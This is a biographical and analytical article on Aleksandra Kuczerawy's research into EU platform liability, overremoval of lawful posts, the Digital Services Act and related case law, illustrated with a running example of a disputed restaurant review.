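# Aleksandra Kuczerawy: career and work on platform liability, free expression and AI in the media

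## Her career and the law she works on

Aleksandra Kuczerawy is a legal researcher at the Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP) of KU Leuven in Belgium, where she leads the media law group. She studies how laws that make online platforms responsible for their users' posts affect freedom of expression. States want defamation, hate speech and pirated films off the internet, and platform companies can remove such material faster than courts can. Kuczerawy asks what a state owes to people whose lawful posts are removed along with it.

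Her fullest answer is in her doctoral thesis, which became the book *Intermediary Liability and Freedom of Expression in the EU* (2018). Since then she has written about the EU's newer platform laws and, with colleagues, about artificial intelligence in the media. Most of this work stems from one EU rule that is more than 25 years old.

### The liability exemption

The rule comes from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 (Directive 2000/31), which covers internet intermediaries, which are companies that carry, store or index other people's content. The directive gives strong protection to internet providers that merely pass data along. It protects hosting providers, which store content at a user's request, only under certain conditions. Social networks are the most important hosting providers here.

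Under Article 14, a hosting provider is not liable for a user's illegal content as long as it has no actual knowledge of it. For damages claims, the provider must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it. If it loses the exemption, its liability depends on ordinary national law, such as defamation or copyright law, and it may still be found not liable. Article 15 prohibits states from imposing general monitoring, which would require intermediaries to check all their users' content for illegality.

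The directive has no procedure for complaints. It left that to the member states, only some of which legislated. Providers usually learn of a problem through a complaint, so the procedures for responding to complaints, collectively called "notice and action", matter a great deal.

Suppose a restaurant owner complains to a social network that a customer's post about rats in his kitchen is defamatory. Nobody at the network knows whether there were rats. If the network keeps the post and a court later finds it defamatory, the network may have to pay, because the complaint alerted it to the problem. If it deletes a truthful post, it loses almost nothing, since one post brings in hardly any revenue and the customer, who agreed to the network's terms of service, is unlikely to sue. Investigating the facts would cost more than deleting the post. Deletion is therefore the safe choice even when the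 complaint is probably wrong, and the resulting removal of lawful content is called overremoval.

The deletion is awkward for lawyers because no official ordered it. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression against the state, and a social network is not the state. *Wrongful moderation*, a Leiden doctoral thesis (Klos, 2022), argues that in many cases the state is still indirectly responsible because of how it regulates the companies. Klos compares the incentives under different liability regimes. Under strict liability, a provider is liable for everything its users post, which gives it a strong incentive to delete. Under broad immunity, which Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act comes close to granting, providers face little threat of liability, but a victim of defamation can usually pursue only the person who wrote the post, who may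 be anonymous. The EU's conditional exemption lies between the two.

In her book, Kuczerawy accepts that companies' involvement in regulating content "may be inevitable". She argues that the EU has a positive obligation to build safeguards into the system, meaning that it must actively protect a right as well as refrain from violating it.

### What the Digital Services Act changed

In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies directly, without the need for national laws to implement it. The DSA kept the ban on general monitoring and, almost word for word, the liability exemption for hosting providers, so providers still have an incentive to delete content. It added procedural rules for deciding whether to remove content. A service's duties depend on its type and increase with its size.

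| Duty under the DSA | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Accept electronic notices of illegal content and decide on them diligently | All hosting providers |
| Give the user reasons for a removal or other restriction | All hosting providers |
| Run an internal appeal system and engage with out-of-court dispute bodies | Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, except micro and small companies |
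| Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights | Platforms and search engines that regulators have designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

The customer who wrote about the rats is better off under these rules. If the network removes her post, it has to tell her why. She can appeal to the network for free for at least six months, and she can go to an independent dispute body, although its decision does not bind the network. The complaint also carries less weight than before, because under the DSA a notice gives a provider knowledge of illegality only if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A dispute about what was in a kitchen probably fails that test.

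Users are also entitled to reasons and an appeal when a platform removes content under its own terms and conditions, which are the basis for a great deal of moderation. In November 2022, Kuczerawy welcomed the new remedies as a good step on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship. She wrote that their effect would depend on how they worked in practice, and that some parts of the regime might be "a bold experiment".

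### Training and the doctorate

Kuczerawy came to this field through information technology law. She earned her law degree at the University of Wrocław in Poland in 2006. According to CPDP's *Aleksandra Kuczerawy*, a speaker profile from a European conference on privacy and data protection, she began working with CBKE, a research centre for the legal and economic aspects of electronic communication, while still a student. She was an exchange student in Zaragoza from September 2005 to February 2006. After graduating, she completed an LL.M., a master's degree in law, in the postgraduate legal informatics programme at the University of Hanover. She first came to Leuven as an exchange student in the summer term of 2007.

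She later took a post there, at a centre then called ICRI and later renamed CiTiP. Three European research projects stand out in her early work. PrimeLife developed tools to help people manage their privacy and identity online over a lifetime. Experimedia ran trials of social and networked media at live venues. REVEAL, the only one close to her later subject, worked on ways to judge whether material on social media can be trusted. Engineers dominate such consortia, and lawyers join them to deal with questions such as data protection. The author's note to Kuczerawy's book lists the three projects under her work since 2010 on privacy and data protection, media law and intermediary liability.

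Her doctoral project ran from November 2012 to June 2018, according to *Aleksandra Kuczerawy*, her entry in the Flemish research register at researchportal.be. Its English title was "Private enforcement of public policy: freedom of expression in the era of online gatekeeping". Peggy Valcke, a professor of law and technology at Leuven, and Eva Lievens supervised it. Paul Lemmens, then a judge at the European Court of Human Rights, sat on the examination committee and wrote the foreword to Kuczerawy's book. In it, he recalls that she wanted from the beginning to bring Article 10 of the Convention into the debate about hosting services, but that it was not clear at first what place it would have. The difficulty, which the deleted restaurant post also raises, was that the case law on Article 10 deals with interference by states, and she wanted to draw standards from it for removals by companies.

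The legal publisher Intersentia released the 426-page book in December 2018. By then she was a postdoctoral researcher at CiTiP and assistant editor of the Cyber Law part of the *International Encyclopedia of Law*.

### The Council of Europe committees

While she was finishing the thesis, Kuczerawy also took part in drafting work on the same subject at the Council of Europe. This Strasbourg organisation is separate from the EU and had 47 member states at the time; the Convention and its court belong to it. For 2016 and 2017, it set up a committee of experts on internet intermediaries (MSI-NET) to draft a recommendation to governments on intermediaries and prepare a study of algorithms and human rights.

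Kuczerawy "participated in the works" of the Council of Europe's committee on internet intermediaries in 2017, according to the author's note to her book. This wording leaves open whether she was a member. The terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET)* (2015), provide for seven government representatives and six independent experts as members. Academic communities, civil society and companies could also send non-voting representatives, and the note's wording would be consistent with that role.

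The committee finished drafting the recommendation in Strasbourg on 18 and 19 September 2017 (Internet & Jurisdiction, *I&J Executive Director Participates in Finalization of Council of Europe Draft Recommendation*, 2017). The draft then went to a steering committee of government representatives. On 7 March 2018 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states, adopted it as Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2. The recommendation does not bind states in the way a treaty does, but IP-Watch (2018), a news service on intellectual property policy, counted some 60 detailed obligations and suggestions for governments in it.

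Several of these points concern overremoval. Authorities should normally have an order from a court, or from another independent body whose decisions a court can review, before they demand that an intermediary restrict content. Exceptions include material that is illegal whatever the context, such as child sexual abuse images. States should not impose general monitoring. They may hold a hosting provider jointly responsible if it knows of illegal content and fails to act quickly, much as under the E-Commerce Directive. But they should avoid notice procedures that encourage the removal of lawful content, such as those with deadlines that are too short. Under a second part of the text, companies should publish clear terms of service, tell users about restrictions on their content and offer them a way to complain.

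The study, *Algorithms and Human Rights*, is broader. It considers in turn how automated decisions may affect rights including fair trial, privacy, freedom of expression and free elections. The discussion of freedom of expression covers automated ranking and removal of content, which users can rarely see and therefore rarely contest. The study concludes, among other things, that public bodies should remain responsible for decisions they base on algorithms.

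Both are collective texts, so no passage in either can safely be attributed to Kuczerawy. The warning about notice procedures is close to the argument of her thesis, but many other scholars made the same criticism in those years.

She also took part in a successor committee on freedom of expression and digital technologies. The Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Freedom of Expression and Digital Technologies (MSI-DIG)* (2020) lists its members, with Natali Helberger, a professor of law and digital technology in Amsterdam, at the head. The committee produced a guidance note on content moderation in 2021.

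### Posts and projects since 2020

In November 2020, a few weeks before the European Commission proposed the DSA, Kuczerawy began a junior postdoctoral mandate from FWO, the Flemish research fund, for a project on the moderation of online content and the rule of law. The rule of law is the principle that power operates under known, general rules, with independent review of its decisions. Platforms fit this principle poorly because the same company writes the rules, applies them and hears the first appeal. After doctoral work on the pressure that states put on companies, Kuczerawy used this project to study how companies exercise the resulting power.

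Kuczerawy has taught media law at Leuven since 2020, in the master's programme in intellectual property and ICT law. Noémie Krack, a co-author of hers who works on AI in the media at CiTiP, has given guest lectures in the course, according to AI4Media's *Legal Researcher*. In September 2022 Kuczerawy sat on Michael Klos's doctoral committee at Leiden.

Researchportal.be lists three further projects under her name. One, from February 2021, is about freedom of thought and mental autonomy. Another, from June 2023, is about the protection of news content on online platforms. It has the same title and starting date as the only project listed there for Lidia Dutkiewicz, a doctoral researcher at CiTiP, so Kuczerawy is probably a supervisor on it.

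The third and largest is ALGEPI, which began in January 2023 with FWO money and has partners in Switzerland, where funding runs until April 2027. It studies algorithmic gatekeepers, the systems that filter, rank and recommend content. The Swiss partner's page, Human-IST's *Understanding ALGorithmic gatekeepers to promote EPIstemic welfare (ALGEPI)*, defines "epistemic welfare" as people's right to know and to encounter trustworthy, independent and diverse information, with respect for their rights over their own data. The researchers plan to develop this idea into a framework, study recommender systems with several empirical methods, and derive legal and other standards from the results. At CiTiP, Dutkiewicz works on the legal aspects of news recommenders and on the imbalance of power between platforms and the media. The project extends Kuczerawy's work beyond the removal of content, because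 rules about removal don't help a news article that is still online but that a recommender never shows to anyone.

Kuczerawy was a fellow at the research centre of the law school at Católica, the Catholic university in Lisbon, in 2024–25. Católica Law's *Aleksandra Kuczerawy* gives her Leuven title as senior fellow, as does *Aleksandra Kuczerawy (Dr)*, an undated profile from the International Institute of Communications, a policy forum. *Contributors* (Smuha, 2025), the list of authors in a handbook edited by a Leuven colleague, lists her as assistant professor. The three biographies are nearly identical apart from the title, which suggests that they are versions of one text from different dates. The most recent title with a firm date is assistant professor, as of February 2025.

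## The doctoral thesis: safeguards when platforms remove content

*Private Enforcement of Public Policy* (Kuczerawy, 2018) starts from how the liability exemption encourages hosting providers to delete posts without weighing the rights on both sides. Anyone can put a provider in this position by complaining, including a business competitor or a political opponent. The provider then has to settle a legal dispute in which it has its own interest, usually without the legal knowledge to do it well. Defamation claims are among the hardest to settle because they depend on disputed facts and on a balance between two people's rights.

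She hypothesizes that states that hand companies this role have a positive obligation to provide adequate safeguards, above all for freedom of expression. "State" here means the legislature, including the EU's. Her main question is which safeguards would make notice and action under Article 14 compatible with freedom of expression.

The method is doctrinal and comparative. Kuczerawy draws criteria from what the case law of the two European courts requires of anyone who restricts speech, then uses them to assess the laws of nine countries. She does not score the countries or pick a best one, since she is looking for practices worth copying. Her material is legislation, case law and scholarship, so the evidence that companies delete too much comes from other people's studies.

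Kuczerawy excludes removals under a platform's own terms of service. This helps her argument, because she can trace every removal she discusses to a law that encouraged it. But it also means her conclusions leave out much everyday moderation.

### Gatekeepers

The thesis's central concept, the gatekeeper, comes from research on wartime eating habits. In 1947 Kurt Lewin published a study of how to get families to eat more of the less popular cuts of beef. He called the wives and mothers who chose the food gatekeepers, because what reached the table depended on them. Lewin saw that the idea also applied to news, and later scholars used it to describe editors.

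Reinier Kraakman brought the idea of gatekeepers into the law of liability in 1986. A state that struggles to deter wrongdoers can make the people whose help they need, such as their lawyers and accountants, liable if they don't withhold that help. Kraakman thought this worked only if the misconduct was serious and hard to deter with ordinary penalties, and the gatekeepers lacked sufficient reasons of their own to stop it. They also had to be able and willing to prevent it reliably, and the law had to be able to get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

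A social network can delete a post, but it has difficulty judging reliably which posts to delete. Unlike an accountant, who has seen the client's books, the network in the restaurant example has never seen the kitchen, so it can't tell misconduct from a truthful warning.

Newer theories of gatekeeping pay more attention to the people subject to it. Kuczerawy values these theories but stays with Kraakman's, because it is about the threat of liability, which comes from the state. She wants the state to keep its duty to protect users even after it has appointed a gatekeeper.

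Because the E-Commerce Directive offers immunity instead of ordering deletions, governments can influence what stays online without having to defend an interference with speech. Kuczerawy calls this "State interference by proxy". She had been publishing on notice and action since 2015, and she used the phrase in the title of a 2016 blog post about the EU's code of conduct on hate speech. In that code, a few large technology companies promised to "take the lead" against such material. She used the phrase again in a 2017 article on positive obligations, and the thesis gives the full legal argument behind it.

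### From Article 10 to a duty to legislate

Article 10 of the Convention allows a state to restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues one of the listed aims and is necessary in a democratic society. Kuczerawy concludes that notice and action is not in itself incompatible with these conditions. She objects that the EU created an incentive to remove content but provided no protection against its effects.

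She uses the case law of the European Court of Human Rights to show that a state can breach the Convention by failing to act. The court held in *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985) that a state's duties can extend to relations between private individuals, and in *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993) that a state cannot escape responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies. *Özgür Gündem v. Turkey* (2000) applied positive obligations to freedom of expression. *VgT v. Switzerland* (2001) concerned a commercial television company's refusal to broadcast an animal welfare group's advertisement. The Swiss government said it did not supervise the company, but the court still treated the refusal as an interference by public authority.

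*Appleby v. the United Kingdom* (2003) is less helpful to her. The owner of a private shopping centre had stopped campaigners from handing out leaflets there, and the campaigners lost because they had other ways to reach the public. The court would consider a state duty to step in only where a ban prevented any effective exercise of free expression or destroyed the essence of the right. A social network could likewise argue that the customer who wrote about the rats can post her warning on another site. Kuczerawy contrasts this with *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi*, a Swedish case from 2008 in which a landlord had ended a tenancy because the tenants would not take down a satellite dish they used to watch television from their native country. The court refused to treat one medium as a substitute for another and found that Sweden had failed to protect the tenants.

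The link to procedure comes from *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005). McDonald's had sued campaigners over a critical leaflet, and the campaigners had to defend themselves without legal aid. The European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom had violated their right to a fair trial and, partly because the proceedings were unfair, their freedom of expression. Protecting freedom of expression may therefore require fair procedures.

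The EU is not a party to the Convention, so Kuczerawy needs a separate argument to bind it as a legislator. She bases this argument on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Court of Justice of the EU interprets. That court has no developed doctrine of positive obligations, but it requires "effective protection" of Charter rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecom operators store data about their customers' communications, partly because the directive had too few safeguards against abuse. Kuczerawy acknowledges that the E-Commerce Directive does not order deletions in the way that directive ordered storage, but she argues that Article 14 leads to deletions anyway and that the EU is therefore failing in its duty to protect users from them.

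The argument that the EU owes users some protection is more convincing than the argument that it owes them a particular list of safeguards. None of these cases concerned a platform that had deleted a user's post, and the Strasbourg court gives states a wide choice of means and will not impose a disproportionate burden on them. In his foreword to Kuczerawy's book, Lemmens, the Strasbourg judge on her examination committee, calls her findings well argued and her safeguards realistic.

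### Five criteria

Kuczerawy reduces the conditions for a lawful restriction to three principles: legal certainty, legitimacy and proportionality. She derives five criteria for a removal procedure from these principles and from the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. She treats the procedural rights as inspiration and doesn't expect a company to behave like a court. She groups the safeguards she recommends under the same five criteria.

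| Criterion | What it demands | Main safeguards she recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of law | People can find the rules and foresee their effects, and the rules limit discretion | An EU regulation that defines its scope, the procedure and the contents of a valid notice; regular transparency reports from companies and states |
| Protection of democratic society | Restrictions serve only the aims listed in Article 10, such as protecting the rights of others | Rules for every kind of unlawful content; a specific list of manifestly illegal content that calls for a quicker response |
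| Tailored response | The measure restricts no more than it has to | Approach the author first, then the platform, and internet providers only as a last resort; remove only the item in dispute; temporary measures; proportionate sanctions |
| Procedural fairness | Both sides get a hearing and a reasoned decision within a reasonable time | Notice to the author before the decision; a right to reply; fixed time limits; reasons for both sides |
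| Effective remedy | Someone can correct a wrong decision | An appeal to the company for either side; access to a court that can order it to restore the post |

Manifest illegality matters most in practice because it determines when a company has to act without waiting for a court. Kuczerawy defines it as illegality that a diligent operator can recognise without further legal or factual analysis. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a news site might have to remove hate speech on its own initiative where the remarks were clearly unlawful. A year later it refused to extend this duty to comments on a Hungarian site, which were offensive and vulgar but not clearly unlawful. Kuczerawy wants legislatures themselves to list the categories of manifestly illegal content, with child sexual abuse material and incitement to violence as the obvious candidates.

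### One complaint in four systems

Kuczerawy applies the criteria to four systems for handling complaints. She chose countries mainly for their informative or unusual formal rules, and looked beyond Europe to include a variety of legal traditions. The dispute about the rats shows how differently the systems treat the same post.

Kuczerawy studies notice and take down, in which a provider removes content after a complaint, in Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Where the law sets out no procedure, the author of a deleted post may never learn why it was removed. Finland, Hungary and the United States have detailed procedures, but only for copyright, and the author is informed after the provider has acted. In the United States the author can then file a counter-notice asking for the material to be restored, but studies have found that very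 few people do. The penalty for perjury covers different statements in the notice and the counter-notice, which makes objecting look riskier than complaining. French law protects authors better because a provider that ignores a private complaint risks liability only if the content is manifestly illegal. It can safely leave other posts up until a court has ruled on them.

Notice and stay down goes further, because the provider must also stop the same content from coming back. The examples are from France and Germany. If a court finds that the customer invented the rats, the network has to block her text from then on. To catch copies, it must search everything its users upload, which Kuczerawy considers at odds with the ban on general monitoring. Automated tools are also poor at judging context, so a filter might block a newspaper report on the case that quotes the post. Kuczerawy rejects the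 system as disproportionate. She returned to it in a 2020 book chapter.

Notice and notice, found in Canada, Chile, France and South Korea, requires much less of the provider. The provider forwards the complaint to the person who posted the content and leaves the content up. If that person stands by the post, the complainant can go to court, and the provider doesn't have to judge who is right. Some copyright holders in Canada abused the system by adding misleading text to their notices, which frightened recipients into paying settlements, so Kuczerawy wants the law to limit what a notice may contain. France and South Korea also used notices as steps towards cutting people off from the internet, a penalty she regards as excessive.

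Under Section 230, American law gives platforms full immunity for most other content, including defamation. The owner can sue only the customer, if he can identify her. The network can also delete her post for its own reasons, and the law gives her no procedure for getting it back. Both may end up without a remedy. Kuczerawy accepts that this is consistent with the US constitution, which protects speech against the state, but thinks it would be "extremely problematic" under the European Convention.

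Kuczerawy ranks six options by how far they intrude on expression. From least to most intrusive, they are full immunity, notice and notice, takedown after the author has had time to reply, takedown by court order, takedown on notice of manifestly illegal content, and stay-down. She recommends against the two extremes and would use the other four for different kinds of content. She ranks takedown by court order as more intrusive than takedown after a reply, which is debatable. A user seems to have more protection if only a court can remove her post than if the company can remove it after hearing her side.

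### The procedure she recommends

In Kuczerawy's scheme, the owner would send a notice stating what is unlawful about the post, where it is and what evidence he has. The network would forward it to the customer without revealing either person's contact details, and she would have a fixed period to reply. The network would then decide and give both its reasons. Either could appeal to the network and then go to court. The DSA later introduced its own version of this right of appeal.

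Kuczerawy would also change the liability rule, so that the network risked liability only if it ignored an order from a court or administrative authority, or a private notice about manifestly illegal content. This change probably protects the customer more than the hearing does, because under the old rule a cautious company could collect statements from both sides and still delete the post. A claim about rats is not manifestly false, so under her rule the network could keep the post up without legal risk until a court decided otherwise.

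Kuczerawy wants these rules in an EU regulation, because the 2000 directive left so much to the member states that the law became fragmented. She also wants legislators to write them. The European Commission had proposed that companies prioritise notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in a type of illegal content, and had suggested that industry could agree on the criteria for choosing them. Kuczerawy sees some merit in the idea but would put the standards in law. She cites Google's programme for trusted copyright complainants as a warning. According to figures from January 2017, 99.95% of the web addresses it processed were not in Google's search index in the first place.

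Kuczerawy published a shorter version of the argument the same year. *Safeguards for Freedom of Expression in the Era of Online Gatekeeping* (2018) describes the system as "delegated private enforcement" and addresses its list of safeguards to EU policy makers.

### Different rules for different content

Christina Angelopoulos and S. Smet proposed in 2016 that a platform's response should depend on the kind of wrong. They recommended notice and notice for copyright and other intellectual property, takedown after a waiting period for defamation, and direct takedown, or sometimes temporary suspension, for hate speech. Courts could order removal in all cases. Kuczerawy adopts this proposal but insists that the same safeguards should apply to every response.

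The two ideas fit together well, but together they give complainants a reason to choose their label carefully. If alleging hate speech leads to the fastest removal, more complaints will allege it. Kuczerawy describes a similar tactic in the United States, where victims of revenge pornography, who have no claim against the platform because of Section 230, sometimes assert copyright in the pictures to get them removed. Their cause is a good one, but a restaurant owner could do the same if the customer's post included a photograph from his website. Kuczerawy would require every notice to state its legal basis and would penalise false statements, which should deter some of this. But someone at the platform would still have to decide which category a complaint belongs in, which is the kind of legal judgment she wants companies to make less often.

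### Cost and delay

Safeguards take time and money. A platform has to forward notices, read replies, write reasons and hear appeals, while the subject of a false post waits. Kuczerawy agrees that speed is an advantage of notice and action, so she allows exceptions. A provider could remove manifestly illegal content before hearing from the author, and could delay telling the author if a warning would harm a police investigation. It could also temporarily block some other material if leaving it up risked serious harm that was more than economic. She would consider such blocking in only one kind of copyright case, illegal streams of live sport.

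Kuczerawy would not drop the right to reply merely to make the process simpler or faster, and she argues that it matters most when an accusation could lead to criminal charges. She also objects to very short deadlines, such as the Commission's 2018 recommendation that platforms generally remove terrorist content within an hour, because they encourage companies to delete lawful posts.

This works better for victims of serious crime than for victims of defamation. If the customer invented the rats and refuses to back down, the owner must rely on the network to remove the claim voluntarily or go to court. His lost business is economic harm, so he probably wouldn't qualify for a temporary block, and the restaurant may close before he wins. Kuczerawy's scheme moves much of the risk of error from the speaker to the person the speaker writes about. That is defensible if overremoval is as common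 as she believes, but the thesis doesn't measure how many people would be harmed by wrongful removals or by failures to remove.

Kuczerawy expects a single set of EU rules to make business easier, especially for smaller companies, and she would require transparency reports only from services that receive at least a certain number of notices a year. Even so, a small forum might still be unable to afford the full procedure for every complaint.

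It is also uncertain how many people would use the new rights. Kuczerawy blames the low number of counter-notices in the United States on intimidating conditions. She prefers the Finnish approach, under which someone who makes a false statement pays for the damage but may owe less, or nothing, if the mistake was reasonable or minor. But she reports in an annex that hardly anyone used Finland's original 2002 takedown procedure either.

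## Monitoring, voluntary removal and appeals in EU platform law

By the time Kuczerawy finished her thesis, EU institutions wanted platforms to look for illegal content as well as respond to complaints about it. To keep illegal content off its service, a platform has to check every post, not just the ones people complain about. In *General Monitoring Obligations* (2019), a short chapter in an anniversary book for her research centre, Kuczerawy describes a shift from liability, where a provider answers for negligence, to responsibility, which calls for proactive measures. She thought the new copyright directive and a proposed regulation on terrorist content in particular challenged the ban on general monitoring. She had also written about the ban's uncertain future that May, in an essay collection introduced in Balkinization's *Introducing New Controversies in Intermediary Liability Law* (2019).

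### Filters for copyright and defamation

Article 13 of the Commission's 2016 copyright proposal required platforms with large amounts of user uploads to keep out works that copyright holders had identified, for example with "effective content recognition technologies". Stalla-Bourdillon, Rosati, Kuczerawy and four colleagues opposed it in an open letter, *An academic perspective on the copyright reform* (2016), which some 40 academics signed.

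They argued mainly that the monitoring duty was general even if the list of songs was specific, because software that looks for a single song has to check every upload by every user. They relied on two Belgian cases from 2011 and 2012, in which the Court of Justice had ruled out orders requiring an internet provider and a social network to filter all their users' material. They also warned that the cost of filters could keep new companies out of the market. Since the proposal did not define "large amounts", even Wikipedia might have had to filter. Kuczerawy later examined Article 13 in a chapter of her own, which researchportal.be dates to 2020.

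The final copyright directive of 2019 kept the duty, renumbered as Article 17, and added a clause against general monitoring. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the filtering rules. The Court refused in 2022, a defeat for the letter's signatories, but it shared part of their concern and held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. The EU's 2021 terrorist content regulation gives platforms one hour to obey a removal order but doesn't let authorities impose general monitoring.

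Defamation is harder to filter than music because there is no reference file to match. The Court of Justice ruled on a defamation case in October 2019, *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland Limited*. Glawischnig-Piesczek chaired the Greens in the Austrian parliament. A Facebook user had shared a news article with a comment that, in the Austrian Supreme Court's English translation, called her a "rotten traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". She wrote to Facebook in July 2016 asking it to delete the comment, and then went to court (Krokida, 2019). She wanted an order that also covered identical allegations and others with equivalent content (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019).

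The Court held that Article 15 allows such an order. A national court may order a hosting provider to remove identical copies, whoever posted them. It may also order the removal of equivalent content if the message is essentially unchanged and the differences in wording don't require the provider to make an independent assessment. According to *Monitoring online content* (2019), a note on the case by the law firm Reed Smith, the Court thought this condition would let providers rely on automated search tools alone. EU law also permits worldwide orders, within the limits of international law. Advocate General Szpunar had advised the Court to restrict the search for equivalent content to the user who posted the original, but the Court set no such limit.

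Kuczerawy wrote a case note of about 30 pages on the ruling, *Injunctions to remove illegal online content under the eCommerce Directive*, for the *Common Market Law Review* (2020). The ruling is hard to reconcile with positions she had already taken. Under the test in the 2016 letter, an order to find every copy of a comment is general, because the provider has to search everyone's posts. Her thesis had rejected stay-down systems for much the same reason. The Court, however, treated the order as specific because the provider knows what it is searching for.

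In the restaurant dispute, an order against a false post about rats could also cover other wordings, such as "his kitchen is full of rats". But a post asking whether the story is true contains nearly the same words, and telling the two apart takes the kind of assessment the Court said providers should not have to make. Stanford CIS (2019), a centre for internet law at Stanford University, criticised the Court for discussing the limits Article 15 sets on filtering but not those that follow from fundamental rights.

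### Voluntary removal

Governments can also ask companies to act voluntarily. In September 2018, ahead of the European elections, the Commission published a Code of Practice on Disinformation, which online platforms and advertisers had agreed to. It defined disinformation as "verifiably false or misleading information" that people spread for profit or to deceive, and that may cause public harm. Much of this material is legal. In *Fighting Online Disinformation*, a 2020 book chapter, Kuczerawy considers what happens when policy makers enlist private companies to suppress lawful speech, and which safeguards the Code could include. The chapter broadens her thesis's concern with "interference by proxy", in which companies removed too much because they might be liable for illegal content, to cover the removal of speech that was not illegal.

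Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* describes how the Code has since become part of the DSA system. Experts it interviewed said that the Code was meant to reduce risks that platforms create and did not mandate removals. Companies have complied less than a critic of state pressure might have feared. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok had considerably reduced their commitments as the Code moved under the DSA. However, Allen points out in *The Digital Services Act*, a paper for a Dublin think tank, that regulators may consider an unexplained failure to apply such a code when deciding whether a platform has breached the DSA.

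The E-Commerce Directive allowed providers to check their users' posts voluntarily, but a provider that did so might learn of illegal content and could lose its liability exemption as a result. In 2017 the Commission reassured providers that they could keep the exemption by removing whatever they found. In a 2018 blog post, *The EU Commission on Voluntary Monitoring*, Kuczerawy argued that the Commission had overlooked the issue of scale, because the more a provider looks, the more it will find, and the greater the chance that it will miss something and be liable for it.

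The Commission had called such checks "Good Samaritan" actions, a term from American law. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court had held an online service liable for a user's defamatory post because the service tried to moderate its forums and missed the post. Congress passed Section 230 to overrule that decision. Kuczerawy objected to the term because the Commission's reading gave providers only half of the American protection.

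| What a provider does when it checks a post voluntarily | EU liability exemption | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises illegal content and removes it promptly | Keeps it | Protected |
| Recognises illegal content and leaves it up | Loses it | Protected, except for certain content such as violations of federal criminal law |
| Looks at the post but misses the illegality | May lose it | Protected, with the same exceptions |

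The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020. Within a month, Kuczerawy argued in *The Good Samaritan that wasn't* (2021), on Verfassungsblog, that Article 6 of the draft did not introduce a real Good Samaritan rule, contrary to what early commentators thought. Under the draft, providers would not lose the liability exemption "solely because" they carried out voluntary investigations. Case law denied the exemption to providers that played an "active" role giving them knowledge or control of content, and moderation alone would no longer count as such a role. But what a provider learned from an investigation could still count as knowledge.

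She gives the example of a moderator trained to look for incitement to violence. He watches a video, finds no incitement and leaves it up, but doesn't notice that it defames someone. The provider may now be liable, because its employee saw the video and so it "knew" or "should have known" about the defamation. Section 230 would protect the provider from liability in this case.

Kuczerawy expected the clause to lead to more removals. It took away one reason for providers not to look for illegal content, but they still faced a penalty if they found it and did not act. A cautious provider would therefore check more posts and delete the doubtful ones. The draft's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, extended the protection to moderation under a provider's own terms, where deleting a post is easier because nobody has to establish that it is illegal. She also saw that the clause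 could discourage monitoring, because the recitals required good faith and diligence, and a provider that checked posts only occasionally might do better not to check at all.

The adopted text, now Article 7, moves the words "in good faith and in a diligent manner" from the recitals into the article. The adopted text also partly answers her question about what diligence means. Under Recital 26, providers should act objectively and proportionately, with safeguards against unjustified removal of legal content, and any automated tools they use should be reliable enough to minimise errors. A provider that deletes everything doubtful is therefore not clearly diligent, which partly addresses her concern about overremoval.

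Her main question, whether a provider that looks for illegal content but misses some keeps its protection, is still largely open. The article retains the word "solely", and the recital still warns that providers cannot necessarily rely on the exemption. The DSA has a test for when a notice gives a provider knowledge, but no equivalent for what a moderator sees. Her own example may be one of the less risky cases for providers, since a moderator watching a video can rarely tell whether a damaging claim is false. If the moderator had overlooked something obviously illegal, such as a banned symbol, the provider would find it harder to claim it did not know.

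### Appeals

In May 2021 Kuczerawy gave a talk on whether the draft DSA protected expression well enough, announced in the Brussels School of Governance's *DSA #8 Safeguards for Freedom of Expression in the DSA* (2021). She assessed the final law in *Remedying Overremoval* (2022), a Verfassungsblog post on appeals. Under Article 17, a hosting provider that restricts a post must give the user its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. Users can do so by three routes, separately or in combination.

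The internal appeal under Article 20 covers decisions to delete content, reduce its visibility, suspend an account or stop a user from earning money from content. Platforms may not decide appeals by automated means alone, and they must reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. People can also appeal when a platform rejects their notice, a right that was not in the Commission's proposal. Kuczerawy considered this addition an improvement because people harmed by a post also have a right to a remedy.

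Article 21 lets either of them take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, without appealing to the platform first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform usually pays even if it wins. The Commission had proposed making the decisions binding, but legislators dropped this, partly to avoid creating private courts. The third route, suing in an ordinary court, remains open throughout. Kuczerawy praised this because she considers courts the best institutions for deciding conflicts between fundamental rights.

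All this happens after the platform has acted, whereas her thesis recommended that authors should normally have a chance to reply beforehand. The EU has since given that right to media organisations. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required very large platforms to send media organisations their reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply before restricting their content under the platform's own terms, as the Commission explained in answer to a European Parliament question. A newspaper that reported the rats would therefore get a chance to reply first, but the customer would not.

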